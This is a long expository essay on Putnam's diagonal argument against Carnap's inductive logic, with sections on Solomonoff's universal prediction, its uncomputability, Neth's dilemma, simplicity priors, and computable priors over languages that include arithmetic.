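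If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, only finitely many others can be ahead of it. Each of those that makes a false prediction eventually drops out, and once they are all gone the method predicts correctly. Putnam thought this was closer to scientific practice than Carnap's approach. He found it implausible that a rule could lead from observations to the best predictions without any "detour" through theory. On his method, two laboratories with the same data may reasonably make different predictions because one has thought of a theory that the other has not.

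In 1994 Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour pointed out that the method's success depends on where the proposals come from. Checking hypotheses against data is computable, but the guarantee covers only hypotheses that somebody proposes. To detect every computable pattern, the method therefore needs a list that contains all of them, and no algorithm can produce such a list. If one could, we could take the first outcome of the first pattern, the second outcome of the second, and so on, and reverse each of them. The result would be a computable pattern that differs from every pattern on the list. Listing all programs would not help, because some of them run forever without giving an outcome at some position, and no algorithm can filter those out.

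In computability theory, the list is an oracle, a source that a method consults without having to compute it. Putnam knew this. He wrote that any method whose predictions depend only on past observations has the same defect as Carnap's, which is why he had the hypotheses come from outside. Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked why Carnap's methods should then be "denied the same privilege". It is also hard to see how anyone could know that human creativity supplies something no algorithm could. If scientists' inventiveness is computable, the proof applies to them too.

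The three suggested reading Putnam more charitably, as recommending a general scheme for building methods. For every computable pattern, some computable version of the scheme learns it, so adopting the scheme doesn't put any computable pattern out of reach. They doubted that this would save his argument, since he would be recommending the scheme while calling every particular version of it inadequate. Sterkenburg adds that Carnap's side has an equally general scheme, which is to choose a list of hypotheses, give each a positive prior, and update the weights on the evidence. The resulting rule will learn any pattern on its list, and for every computable pattern there is a computable rule of this kind whose list includes it.

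This seems to defeat Putnam's claim that his method can do something that probabilities cannot. It is less helpful to Carnap's original project. Carnap wanted c(h,e) to depend only on the hypothesis, the evidence and the rules of logic. If it also depends on which theories people have thought of, then different lists of theories can give different degrees of confirmation, and logic does not determine which is correct.

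### Carnap's reply

Carnap's most direct answer was that Putnam had criticized systems Carnap had never proposed. Putnam's individuals come in an order, but Carnap's published systems treat them as interchangeable, so swapping the names of two balls makes no difference. On this view, the failure to alternate shows only that the rule was used outside its proper domain. But Carnap knew that order often matters. Groves quotes a late passage in which Carnap observes that rain is much more common just after rain than in general. He planned to develop languages with numbered positions for such cases, so this answer could only postpone the problem.

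For those languages, Carnap said he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes immediately before it. Alternation has a span of one, and the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 has a span of two. The prime-number pattern has no finite span, because the gaps between primes can be arbitrarily long and no fixed number of preceding 0s is enough to determine whether a 1 comes next. Carnap was content to exclude it because he thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

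This restriction does remove the contradiction. An algorithm can list all the exact patterns of finite span and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The resulting rule is computable and learns every one of them, and Putnam's construction then produces a sequence that has no finite span. But the restriction may still be unacceptable. Putnam insisted that existing inductive methods could establish the prime-number law, and he seems to be right. A radio astronomer who received pulses at exactly the prime-numbered seconds would eventually notice the pattern. However, Putnam needed existing methods to be able to find *every* computable pattern, which is a far stronger claim than that they can find the primes.

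Groves describes three further objections that Carnap raised in 1963. One was that a measure of support should consider simplicity, so at any stage a simple false hypothesis might score higher than a complicated true one. Groves finds this plausible, but it is hard to see why it would do more than delay learning. If only finitely many hypotheses rank as simpler than the true one, observation will eventually refute those that predict wrongly.

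Carnap also argued that a rule's long-run behavior has little to do with how useful it is. Groves imagines a system that works perfectly for the first 100 trillion observations and then goes wrong. Nobody would ever have reason to regret using it. This is a good reply for a sophisticated rule that first fails very late, but it does not help (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2), which is already doing worse than coin-tossing at the fourth outcome.

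Finally, Carnap rejected the idea that inductive logic should tell people which hypotheses to accept. Suppose that 60 of the 100 balls drawn from an urn were black and 40 were white, and that you can win $100 by correctly naming the colour of the next one. The evidence is too weak for you to accept either "it will be black" or "it will be white", but you should still name black. Carnap is right about the urn, and Groves thinks the objection is reasonable. But Putnam's condition concerns the probability of the next outcome, not whether to accept a hypothesis. Carnap wanted people to use that probability when they bet, and the gambler who relies on Carnap's rule for an alternating sequence loses every bet.

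### Some rule for every pattern

Putnam proved that for every computable rule there is a computable pattern that the rule does not learn. This is easy to mistake for the stronger claim that there is a computable pattern that no computable rule learns. The stronger claim is false, because for any computable pattern, a rule that simply predicts it with certainty is computable and right from the start. There is also no computable pattern that every computable rule learns, since another computable rule could always predict the opposite.

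Given any list of patterns that an algorithm can produce, one computable rule can learn them all. If a sequence defeats a rule, we can build a new rule that learns that sequence and everything the old rule learned, but a different sequence will defeat the new rule. The theorem rules out a computable rule that learns every computable pattern. The same reasoning has since appeared in an argument that every computable language model must sometimes give false answers.

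A universal rule could be one that succeeds whatever computable process generates the observations, or one that does as well as any other method people could use. Sterkenburg shows that the proof excludes a computable rule of either kind. The sequence that defeats a computable rule is itself computable, so some other computable method predicts it perfectly while the rule's losses grow without limit. A weighted mixture of all computable rules would avoid this, but no algorithm can compute it.

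### Unlearned patterns and unjustified beliefs

Carnap held that a false prediction does not show that the procedure behind it was incorrect. So does it matter for justification if a rule never learns some pattern?

A person can reasonably miss a computable pattern. Someone might watch the binary digits of π, starting from the millionth, without knowing where they come from. The sequence is computable, but it looks to her like a series of coin tosses, so she gives each digit a probability of about 1/2 for the rest of her life. Nothing in her evidence or in the reasons available to her makes her belief unreasonable. Putnam's first condition doesn't limit how long a rule may take to learn a pattern, so a rule could fail it even if every probability anyone ever saw it assign was sensible.

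In other cases, failing to learn a pattern clearly does matter. After a thousand strictly alternating outcomes, it is no longer reasonable to give the next one a probability of about 1/2. The rule (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2) gives much the same probabilities for the alternating sequence as for the digits of π, but they are justified only for π, because anyone can see the alternation.

The sequences in Putnam's proof are more like alternation than like π in this respect. Anyone who can apply a computable rule can also compute the sequence that defeats it. Suppose a woman who uses such a rule computes that sequence and finds that it matches her first thousand observations. She has what looks like an excellent reason to expect the next outcome to match too, but her rule gives a match a probability of 1/2 or less. It would be more reasonable for her to depart from the rule than to follow it, and a similar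 situation could arise for any computable rule.

The thousand observations also fit a pattern that diverges at the next step, and as with grue, we can't tell from their form alone which pattern to project. Someone could defend the rule on these grounds, but the same defense would excuse a person who still gave even odds after a thousand alternating outcomes. If we don't accept it in that case, then no computable rule gives the right degree of support on all possible evidence. The woman can adopt a better rule that takes account of what she has noticed, and it may work for the rest of her life, but it will have a defeating sequence of its own.

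## Does Solomonoff's universal prediction escape Putnam's proof?

Carnap's defenders could answer Putnam by choosing a list of hypotheses and giving each one a positive prior, but any list that an algorithm can produce leaves out some computable pattern. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to include every computable pattern. He worked independently of Putnam and took from Carnap the problem of how strongly a long sequence of symbols supports each possible next symbol. Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff as aiming for a method "at least as good as any other that may be proposed", the kind of learning machine that Putnam had argued could not exist.

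### Predicting with a weighted mixture

Solomonoff's basic idea already works with two rules. One is Carnap's rule with λ = 2, which never learns to alternate. The other predicts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on with certainty. We combine them into a mixture, with a weight of 7/8 on Carnap's rule and 1/8 on the alternating rule. The mixture gives each sequence the weighted sum of the probabilities that the two rules give it. Carnap's rule gives "1, 0" a probability of 1/6 and the alternating rule gives it 1, so the mixture gives it 7/8 × 1/6 + 1/8 × 1 = 13/48.

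The probability that the next outcome is a 1 is the mixture's probability for the sequence so far followed by a 1, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. This is the same as taking a weighted average of the two rules' predictions and, after each outcome, moving weight towards the rule that gave it the higher probability.

We can score any rule by its *loss*. If a rule gave probability p to the actual outcome, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if p was 1, 1 bit if p was 1/2 and 2 bits if p was 1/4. The probability a rule gives to a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each outcome in turn, so its total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the whole sequence.

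| Position | Outcome | Probability from Carnap's rule | Probability from the mixture | Carnap's total loss, in bits | Mixture's total loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 2.58 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 3.58 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 4.91 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 2.84 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 7.13 | 2.93 |

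After ten outcomes, Carnap's rule has lost 11.4 bits and the mixture just under 3. The mixture's loss stays below 3 bits however long the alternation continues.

This limit comes from the weight of 1/8, and a short derivation shows why. Let M(x) be the probability that a mixture gives to a sequence x, let μ_i(x) be the probability that rule i gives it, and let w(i) be the weight of rule i. M(x) is a sum that contains w(i) × μ_i(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so

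M(x) ≥ w(i) × μ_i(x), and therefore

−log M(x) ≤ −log μ_i(x) − log w(i).

The left side of the second line is the mixture's total loss, and −log μ_i(x) is the total loss of rule i. So the mixture loses at most −log w(i) more than rule i, which is 3 bits for a weight of 1/8 and about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million. This bound holds for every sequence, regardless of its length or what produced it.

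### Every computable rule at once

The derivation doesn't require a finite number of rules. Since we can number all programs, we can also list the computable probability measures and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. For every computable pattern, some measure on the list predicts it with certainty. The mixture's total loss on that pattern is therefore finite, so its predictions approach certainty and it meets Putnam's first condition. If the outcomes instead come from a coin that lands heads two times in three, or from any other computable random process, the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

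This still assumes that the process is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the assumption as very weak, because every physical system we know of seems to satisfy it. But the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

The loss bound offers a way to avoid this dispute. Sterkenburg compares it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that we cannot show that induction will succeed, but we may be able to show that it will succeed if any method does. If people can use only computable methods, the mixture loses at most a fixed amount more than any method they could have used, even in an uncomputable world.

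However, the mixture is not itself computable. It gives every computable pattern a positive probability, and Putnam's construction shows that no computable prior can do that.

Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable because no algorithm can filter out of its list the programs that sometimes run for ever, as Solomonoff knew in 1964. The hypotheses for Putnam's rival method have the same problem. The mixture does almost as well as every computable method, but people who can use only computable methods can't use it.

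### Admitting programs that never halt

Solomonoff also proposed other versions of his method, which Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, later made rigorous. These versions solve the problem by not filtering the list.

The same step had already worked for ordinary functions. If an algorithm lists only computable functions that always return a number, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, it misses at least one, g(n) = f_n(n) + 1, just as a list of computable patterns does. If the list instead contains *every* program, including those that sometimes run for ever, then the program for g, now defined from this new list, is on it too, perhaps as number 50. Given the input 50, that program has to run itself and add 1 to the answer, so it never halts and never gives an answer that could cause a contradiction. An algorithm can produce this longer list, and one universal program can run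 every program on it.

We can do the same with probabilities by imagining a machine that reads the results of fair coin tosses, one at a time, and writes 1s and 0s that it cannot erase. The probability it gives to a sequence x is the chance that its output begins with x. A machine that copies the tosses gives every sequence of ten digits a probability of 1/1,024. Every computable probability measure comes from some machine of this kind.

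Some of these machines can run for ever without writing any more output. Suppose a machine writes 1s for ever if the first toss is heads. If the first toss is tails, it reads a second, then writes 0s for ever on heads but runs for ever without writing anything on tails. Its output begins with a 1 with probability 1/2 and with a 0 with probability 1/4, and with probability 1/4 it writes nothing. The function that gives each string the probability that the machine's output begins with it is a *semi-measure*. The probabilities a semi-measure gives to "x, then 0" and "x, then 1" can add up to less than the probability of x, whereas for an ordinary probability measure they always equal it.

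The values of a semi-measure are lower semi-computable, like the total weight of the halting programs. To approximate the value for x from below, we run the semi-measure's machine on every possible series of tosses, a few steps at a time. Whenever a series makes the machine write x, we add the probability of that series to a running total.

Finally, we give every machine a positive weight and add up their weighted semi-measures, as before. An algorithm can list all the machines and approach each semi-measure from below, so with computable weights it can also approach the sum from below. The mixture is therefore a lower semi-computable semi-measure and belongs to the class it mixes, which includes all the computable measures. Mathematicians call it a *universal* element of that class because its loss exceeds that of the ith machine's semi-measure by at most −log w(i).

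People have tried to interpret the missing probability, for example as the chance that the sequence ends or that the universe does. Sterkenburg thinks semi-measures are mainly a formal necessity, needed to get a class with a universal element.

### The second diagonal proof

The universal semi-measure meets Putnam's first condition and seems to meet a reasonable weakening of the second. But it assigns probabilities to whole sequences, so to predict the next outcome we have to divide one of those probabilities by another.

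When approximations of two numbers rise towards their true values, the ratio between them can rise or fall. Suppose the current approximations are 0.10 for "x, then 1" and 0.15 for x, which makes the predicted probability of a 1 about 0.67. If the approximation for x rises to 0.30, the prediction falls to 0.33. If the approximation for "x, then 1" then rises to 0.25, the prediction goes back up to 0.83. The predictions are limit-computable, since these guesses eventually settle, but this procedure doesn't approach them from below.

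Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no other procedure does either. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, which adapts Putnam's.

Suppose an algorithm could approach the predictions from below. We could then build a sequence in blocks, as before, putting a 0 after each run of 1s that is long enough to bring the probability of another 1 above 1/2. To find such a run, we apply the algorithm to runs of every length, a few steps at a time. The search always succeeds, because "this beginning, then all 1s" is a computable pattern, which the rule learns to predict. Since the approximations never fall, once one exceeds 1/2, the true probability does too.

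The resulting sequence is computable, and the rule gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. So the rule fails to learn a computable pattern. But we know that it learns every computable pattern, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

The proof doesn't apply to predictions that are merely limit-computable, because a guess above 1/2 may later fall back, so we would never know when to write the 0. But counting every limit-computable rule as a possible method still doesn't give us a universal one. With an oracle for the halting problem, we could compute any such rule's predictions, and Putnam's original construction would then produce a sequence that defeats it. That sequence is limit-computable, so some other limit-computable rule predicts it perfectly. According to Sterkenburg, repeating the two proofs with stronger oracles rules out a universal method at every higher level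 as well.

It is also unclear how anyone could use a limit-computable rule. A person who has to bet on the next outcome must eventually stop improving the approximation and act on it. If an algorithm determines when to stop, the person is following a computable rule, and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no algorithm could determine this, people can't carry out the method.

The simple mixture of computable measures learns every computable pattern, as the Solomonoff–Levin rule does, but the mixture's probabilities add up to 1. The added complication of semi-measures was therefore justified only if it led to a usable method, and giving up on computability removes that justification.

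### The gold standard

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the rule is uncomputable, but they still think Solomonoff may have solved the problem of formalizing inductive inference. Part of their case is that the rule, unlike Carnap's, can give "all ravens are black" a positive prior even if there are infinitely many ravens, and that the law's probability approaches 1 if it is true. The total error is also finite. If the shortest program that produces an infinite sequence is 100 bits long, the differences between 1 and the probability the rule gave to each actual outcome add up to no more than about 70.

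After n black ravens in a row, the probability that Solomonoff's rule gives to an exception depends on how short a program can produce the number n. Oddly, this makes an exception more probable after 1,000,000 black ravens than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that this may seem absurd, but they reply that simple numbers are more likely to be significant in a highly structured world, and that both probabilities are tiny. Their reply is fair if we care only about the number of mistakes, but it is hard to accept as a claim about how strongly the evidence supports the next prediction.

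Rathmanner and Hutter respond to the objection that Solomonoff's theory is uncomputable by adopting his idea that it can serve as a "gold standard" for methods people can use. A chess program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. No computer will ever finish that search, but programs that approximate it have beaten the world champion. Rathmanner and Hutter see little practical difference between an uncomputable problem and one that would take far too long to compute.

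The comparison with chess seems to fail in an important respect. A large enough computer would play perfect chess after a finite search, and ordinary computers already play simple endgames perfectly. But no finite amount of computing produces a rule that learns every computable pattern. Every approximation to Solomonoff's rule that we could run therefore lacks this ability, which was the reason for approximating the rule.

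Their best practical example is context tree weighting, a method first developed for compressing data. It efficiently mixes a huge number of rules, each predicting the next symbol from a limited number of the symbols just before it. Carnap answered Putnam with a very similar restriction, to "laws of finite span", and a method restricted in this way could not learn the pattern of the primes.

### Neth's dilemma

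Solomonoff's weights depend on a choice of universal machine, which acts as a programming language. In Python, a program that prints 0s for ever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever. In a language whose basic commands suited the second pattern, the second program could be shorter. So after ten 0s, one Solomonoff prior may predict another 0 while a second predicts a 1. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this is the problem of green and grue again.

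The usual reply is that the choice of universal machine matters less as evidence accumulates. One universal machine can imitate another if it first reads a fixed set of instructions, so each Solomonoff prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. If two such priors are adjusted so that their probabilities add up to 1, their predictions therefore converge with probability 1 according to either prior. This doesn't help someone who has seen only a few emeralds. Neth grants the reply only for the sake of argument.

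Uncomputability also has a standard reply, which is to use a computable approximation. Neth's dilemma is that a defender can't give both replies. By Putnam's proof, any computable approximation that is a proper probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case they aren't guaranteed to converge.

Two simple computable priors show how this can happen. Ann treats every outcome as a fair coin toss. Bob gives half his weight to the fair coin and half to the pattern "all 0s", which Ann's prior gives probability zero. After ten 0s in a row, Bob gives the next 0 a probability of 0.9995, while Ann still gives it 1/2. More 0s will never bring their predictions together, and Bob initially gave this lasting disagreement a probability of at least 1/2. Neth cites Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's general theorem that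 if one prior gives some event a positive probability and a second prior gives it zero, the first must also give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they learn the same evidence.

If we allowed only approximations that agree about which sequences have probability zero, they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the start, although Solomonoff's theory was supposed to exclude none.

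A referee suggested to Neth that a person might really hold one of the uncomputable priors and use approximations only to work out and report her probabilities. Neth doubts that anything physical could have an uncomputable prior. Even if a person could have one, she would often have no good reason to think that the probability she reported was close to the one she held, because no algorithm can give a reliable bound on the error in an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. People who report a length from a rough measurement, by contrast, have some idea how far off it may be.

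### Does the theory favour simplicity?

Many people value Solomonoff's theory less for its guarantees than for seeming to justify Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter give each hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every computable hypothesis gets a positive weight, which halves with each additional bit. They call this prior "completely objective".

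They also argue that the preference for short programs follows from treating all programs alike. Suppose every program of exactly 20 bits is equally likely. If the first 8 bits are enough to produce a pattern, the other 12 can be anything, so 4,096 of the programs produce it. If a pattern needs the first 12 bits, only 256 do. The first pattern therefore gets sixteen times the weight of the second.

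Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, concluded that this justification does not work, and his later chapter gives several reasons. One is that we don't have to treat programs equally. We get exactly the same family of priors if we replace the fair coin tosses with biased ones, or with many other computable random sources, even though a program's weight then no longer depends only on its length.

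His main objection is that simplicity plays no part in the proof that the rule succeeds. The proof requires only that every computable measure has a positive weight. We could give some very complicated patterns larger weights than "all 1s", and the mixture would still learn every computable pattern.

A defender could answer that the size of the weights affects how *quickly* the mixture learns. It does, since the bound is −log w(i), which with Solomonoff's weights is smallest for patterns with short programs. But if we gave the largest weights to other patterns, the mixture would learn those quickly instead. To show that Solomonoff's weights are better, we need a reason to expect patterns whose programs are short in the language we happened to choose. Rathmanner and Hutter think experience gives us one, because the world is full of structure. They may well be right, but this is an inductive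 assumption about the world, and the mathematics doesn't establish it.

### An ideal for machine learning?

Machine learning researchers have recently returned to Solomonoff's theory, partly hoping to explain why large neural networks do so well on data they were not trained on. In 2026 Sterkenburg assessed whether the theory could serve these researchers as an ideal and gave a largely negative answer.

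The claim that learning systems are getting closer to Solomonoff's rule has very little content as a description of the field. For any computable method, even the rule that cannot learn to alternate, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing steps so that the method counts as an approximation.

The theory also gives little practical guidance. There are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, and it does not specify which one to approximate or which approximations will predict better in the short run. Sterkenburg thinks the guidance amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether all the math was needed for that.

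His example is a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who set the parameters of neural networks at random and looked at which functions the networks computed. Simple functions were much more common. A function's probability roughly halved with each additional unit of complexity, which they measured with a standard data compression method. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's prior and suggested exploring the connection.

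Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that the connection helps explain it. The compression method measures one kind of simplicity, and the networks' preference for that kind is an inductive assumption like any other. He thinks researchers should instead ask which kinds of data suit that assumption.

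## Can degrees of support be computed in a language rich enough for science?

Solomonoff's rule gives probabilities to strings of symbols, and Carnap mostly worked with languages that describe individuals by a few simple properties. Scientific hypotheses, however, are sentences about quantities and relations, with words such as "every" and "some". Carnap's critics often complained that he had defined degree of confirmation only for languages far too simple to express them. In *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956), Putnam pointed out that this objection applied to every attempt to analyse induction by weighing possible worlds, and he proposed a definition for languages of the kind science would need. In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1963), he still described the final goal as a definition for a language "rich enough for the formalization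 of empirical science as a whole", but he now argued that the project was misguided.

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, a preprint last updated in June 2026, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel find two constraints in Putnam's writings. The language must be able to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities must be accessible, so that people can reason with them. Computability would be the best kind of access, and the preprint investigates how close we can get to it once the language includes arithmetic.

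### Adding arithmetic

Even a simple law about coin tosses can require arithmetic. To state that a coin lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses, we have to define "prime", and the definition uses multiplication and the word "every".

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, use a language that has addition, multiplication, "every", "some", names for the natural numbers, and a few empirical predicates, such as H(n) for "toss n lands heads". The numbers and the facts of arithmetic are the same in every possible world, but H(13), like other empirical sentences, is true in some worlds and false in others. The language can express the law about primes, the claim that some algorithm generates the tosses, and the claim that the tosses are typical of a fair coin.

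A probability in this framework has to meet three conditions. Any sentence that is true in every world, including every truth of arithmetic, has probability 1. If two sentences are never true in the same world, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of "there is an x such that..." is the limit of the probabilities of "0 is such a number", "0 or 1 is such a number", "0, 1 or 2 is such a number", and so on.

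For a fair coin, the probability of at least one heads in n tosses is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ. This approaches 1 as n grows, so "some toss lands heads" gets probability 1. "Every toss lands heads" gets the limit of (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0. Carnap had treated laws about infinitely many individuals in the same way.

Gaifman and Snir prove that, with probability 1, the probability someone assigns to any hypothesis in the language approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false as they learn the results of more and more tosses. They call this an "inner" justification because the "probability 1" is calculated from the person's own prior. If someone's prior gives a true law probability 0, they will never come to believe it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their prior also gives probability 0 to the set of worlds in which the law holds. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long learning will take.

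### Tarski's theorem

A formula of arithmetic *defines* a set of numbers if those numbers, and no others, satisfy it. For example, "there is a y such that y + y = x" defines the even numbers. Definability is a very weak requirement, because arithmetic can define every computable quantity, every limit-computable one, and many that no algorithm converges to.

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no arithmetical formula defines the set of code numbers of true arithmetical sentences. Suppose a formula True(x) did define it. Gödel's coding method would then let us construct an arithmetical sentence S that is true exactly when True(x) does *not* hold of S's own code. This contradicts the supposition, because True(x) leaves out a true sentence if S is true and includes a false one if S is false.

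But a Gaifman–Snir probability would give us such a formula if it were definable. Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes must have probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, whether or not anyone has proved it. The same goes for every other arithmetical sentence, so "the sentence with code x has a probability above 1/2" would define arithmetical truth. Therefore, no probability of this kind is definable, let alone computable.

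This applies even to the fair coin. We can easily compute the probability of any particular run of tosses. But the probability of "toss 1 lands heads and Goldbach's conjecture is true" is 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, and no algorithm can settle all questions of this kind.

### The repair

Gaifman and Snir were aware of this problem. They noted that the probability of every sentence is fixed by the probabilities of the *elementary* sentences, which combine claims like "toss 13 lands heads" using only "and", "or" and "not". They therefore count a probability as definable if it is definable for elementary sentences, and as computable if it is computable for them. By this standard the fair coin's prior is computable, and so are most probabilities that statisticians use.

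What we can then work out about other sentences depends on how they use "every" and "some".

| Sentence | Probability for a fair coin | What any computable prior of this kind lets us do |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 13 lands heads | 1/2 | Compute the probability |
| Some toss lands heads | 1 | Approach it from below |
| Every toss lands heads | 0 | Approach it from above |
| After every toss, some later toss lands heads | 1 | Take a limit of values that are themselves limits |

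Each further switch between "every" and "some" in a sentence can put its probability one level further from being computable. Because there is no highest level, no single formula defines the probabilities of all sentences.

Mercier and colleagues object that the repair removes the reason for adding arithmetic. The only arithmetical terms in elementary sentences are the names of numbers, so the definable part of the prior covers only claims about particular tosses. We could extend it to arithmetical sentences up to some fixed level of complexity. But to keep the prior computable, we would have to allow only those whose "every" and "some" range over a limited stretch of numbers, a restriction they call "draconian".

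They are right about the language as a whole, but the repair helps more with individual hypotheses than they suggest. Suppose a prior gives half its weight to the prime-number law and half to a fair coin. The probability that the first ten tosses fit the law is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.5005. The law can't be more probable than that, and including more tosses lowers the bound towards 1/2. For any law of this simple form, a computable prior gives us upper bounds that approach the law's true probability, although in general we can't tell how much further they will fall.

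Someone who just wants to predict the next toss needs only elementary sentences. Her main obstacle is still Putnam's 1963 proof that no computable rule learns every computable pattern. But she gives up measuring how strongly the evidence supports a theory, which was the purpose of Putnam's first constraint.

### Dogmatic priors

Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences. They credit Putnam with the idea of using a diagonal argument, and generalize his result to show that we can always make a definable prior less dogmatic, but only by making it more complex.

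One consistent hypothesis gets probability 0 from *every* definable prior, even by their relaxed standard. Under this hypothesis, toss n lands heads exactly when n is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic. No formula of pure arithmetic can define truth, but once H is available, a single sentence can state the conditions the heads must meet. For instance, the toss for "not A" must land heads exactly when the toss for A lands tails. Only the set of true sentences meets all the conditions.

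Suppose a definable prior gave this hypothesis a positive probability. Then an arithmetical sentence would be true exactly when there was a positive probability both that the hypothesis held and that the sentence's toss landed heads. That would again define arithmetical truth, which is impossible.

Carnap would presumably have replied that no physicist would take this hypothesis seriously. That seems fair, and most scientists could accept a prior that excludes it. Still, the result is stronger than Putnam's in one way, because this one hypothesis about the coin defeats every definable prior, however complex, while Putnam's argument uses a different sequence to defeat each computable rule.

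### Replacing truth with provability

Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that every individual has a name in the language. This is a natural assumption. If we picture swans as a sequence, "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. They prove that the limit condition follows from this assumption and the other two conditions.

They then show that the limit condition causes the same problem even if we require certainty only about what we can prove. Suppose we can check by calculation whether a number has some property, such as being an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If some number has the property, the calculation gives us a proof of this in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, so the claim "some number has this property" gets probability 1. If no number has the property,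 Peano arithmetic refutes each instance separately, so every finite disjunction of instances gets probability 0. The limit condition then gives the claim probability 0, even if no proof rules out all the instances at once.

The same reasoning works for sentences with more uses of "every" and "some", one step at a time. Every truth of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1, and Tarski's theorem applies again.

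Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the limit condition. They require only that every theorem of Peano arithmetic gets probability 1, and that when two sentences provably can't both be true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities. Such a prior can assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove.

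Dropping the limit condition has a drawback that the preprint does not emphasize. A prior can now give probability 1 to heads on each numbered toss, taken individually, and also give probability 1 to "some toss lands tails". This breaks neither of the new rules, because a proof can use only finitely many of the claims about individual tosses, and no finite number of them contradicts "some toss lands tails". But it is a strange combination of beliefs for an inductive logic to allow, since much of the purpose of inductive logic was to connect laws with their instances.

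### A limit-computable prior

Some priors that meet the weaker conditions are limit-computable. To construct one, we go through all the sentences of the language in order. We keep each sentence if it is consistent with Peano arithmetic and the choices already made, and otherwise keep its negation. The resulting list contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. We give probability 1 to everything on the list and 0 to everything else.

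No algorithm can tell in general whether a sentence is consistent with the earlier choices, but we can assume that it is until we find a contradiction, then reverse that choice and reconsider the later ones. The first ten choices can change at most 1,023 times, because there are 1,024 possible combinations and we never return to one we have ruled out. Each choice therefore settles eventually, but we never know whether it will change again.

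Evidence can't change a prior that contains only 0s and 1s. Mercier and colleagues solve this by making several lists that start from different empirical claims and taking a weighted mixture of them. If one list starts from "toss 1 lands heads" and another from "toss 1 lands tails", each with a weight of 1/2, observing the first toss moves all the weight to one of the lists.

This proves that a limit-computable prior can change with evidence, but this one would be a very poor guide to a real coin. Each list fixes the result of every toss in advance, so a mixture of two gives positive probability to at most two of the 1,024 possible results of ten tosses. A mixture of infinitely many lists, one for each possible finite run of tosses, would do better, and it would still be limit-computable if the weights were computable.

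Limit computability is also too weak for Putnam's second constraint. Mercier and colleagues compare it with statistical methods that are guaranteed to be right only as the sample grows without limit. People reasonably use these methods on finite samples because they often know something about the size of the error. For example, a pollster with a random sample of 1,000 voters can expect to be within about three percentage points of the true figure most of the time. There is no such bound for a limit-computable prior or the conditional probabilities we get from it.

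### Nothing simpler is possible

The preprint's main negative result is that no computable prior meets even the weaker conditions. The proof shows that such a prior would let an algorithm produce a complete and consistent list of sentences.

Suppose we could compute the prior. We again go through the sentences in order, but choose by probability. If the choices so far have a positive joint probability, it stays positive when we add A, when we add "not A", or in both cases. We compute the two new probabilities more and more precisely until we can tell that one is above 0, and make that choice. The choices never contradict Peano arithmetic, because any combination that did would have probability 0. So the algorithm would produce a complete list consistent with Peano arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its general form, rules out any such algorithm.

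Mercier and colleagues also claim that no semi-computable prior meets the conditions. They say little about this case, but a short argument supports their claim. Suppose an algorithm could approach every probability from below, including those of A and "not A". These two probabilities add up to 1, so each lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A. The bounds close in on the probability of A from both sides, so we could compute it as precisely as we like, which we have just seen is impossible. The same argument works if the algorithm approaches every probability from above. It doesn't apply to Solomonoff's semi-measures, because their probabilities can add up to less than 1.

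The work is a preprint, so referees may not have checked it yet, but the proofs are short and rely on well-known theorems, and the central result looks secure.

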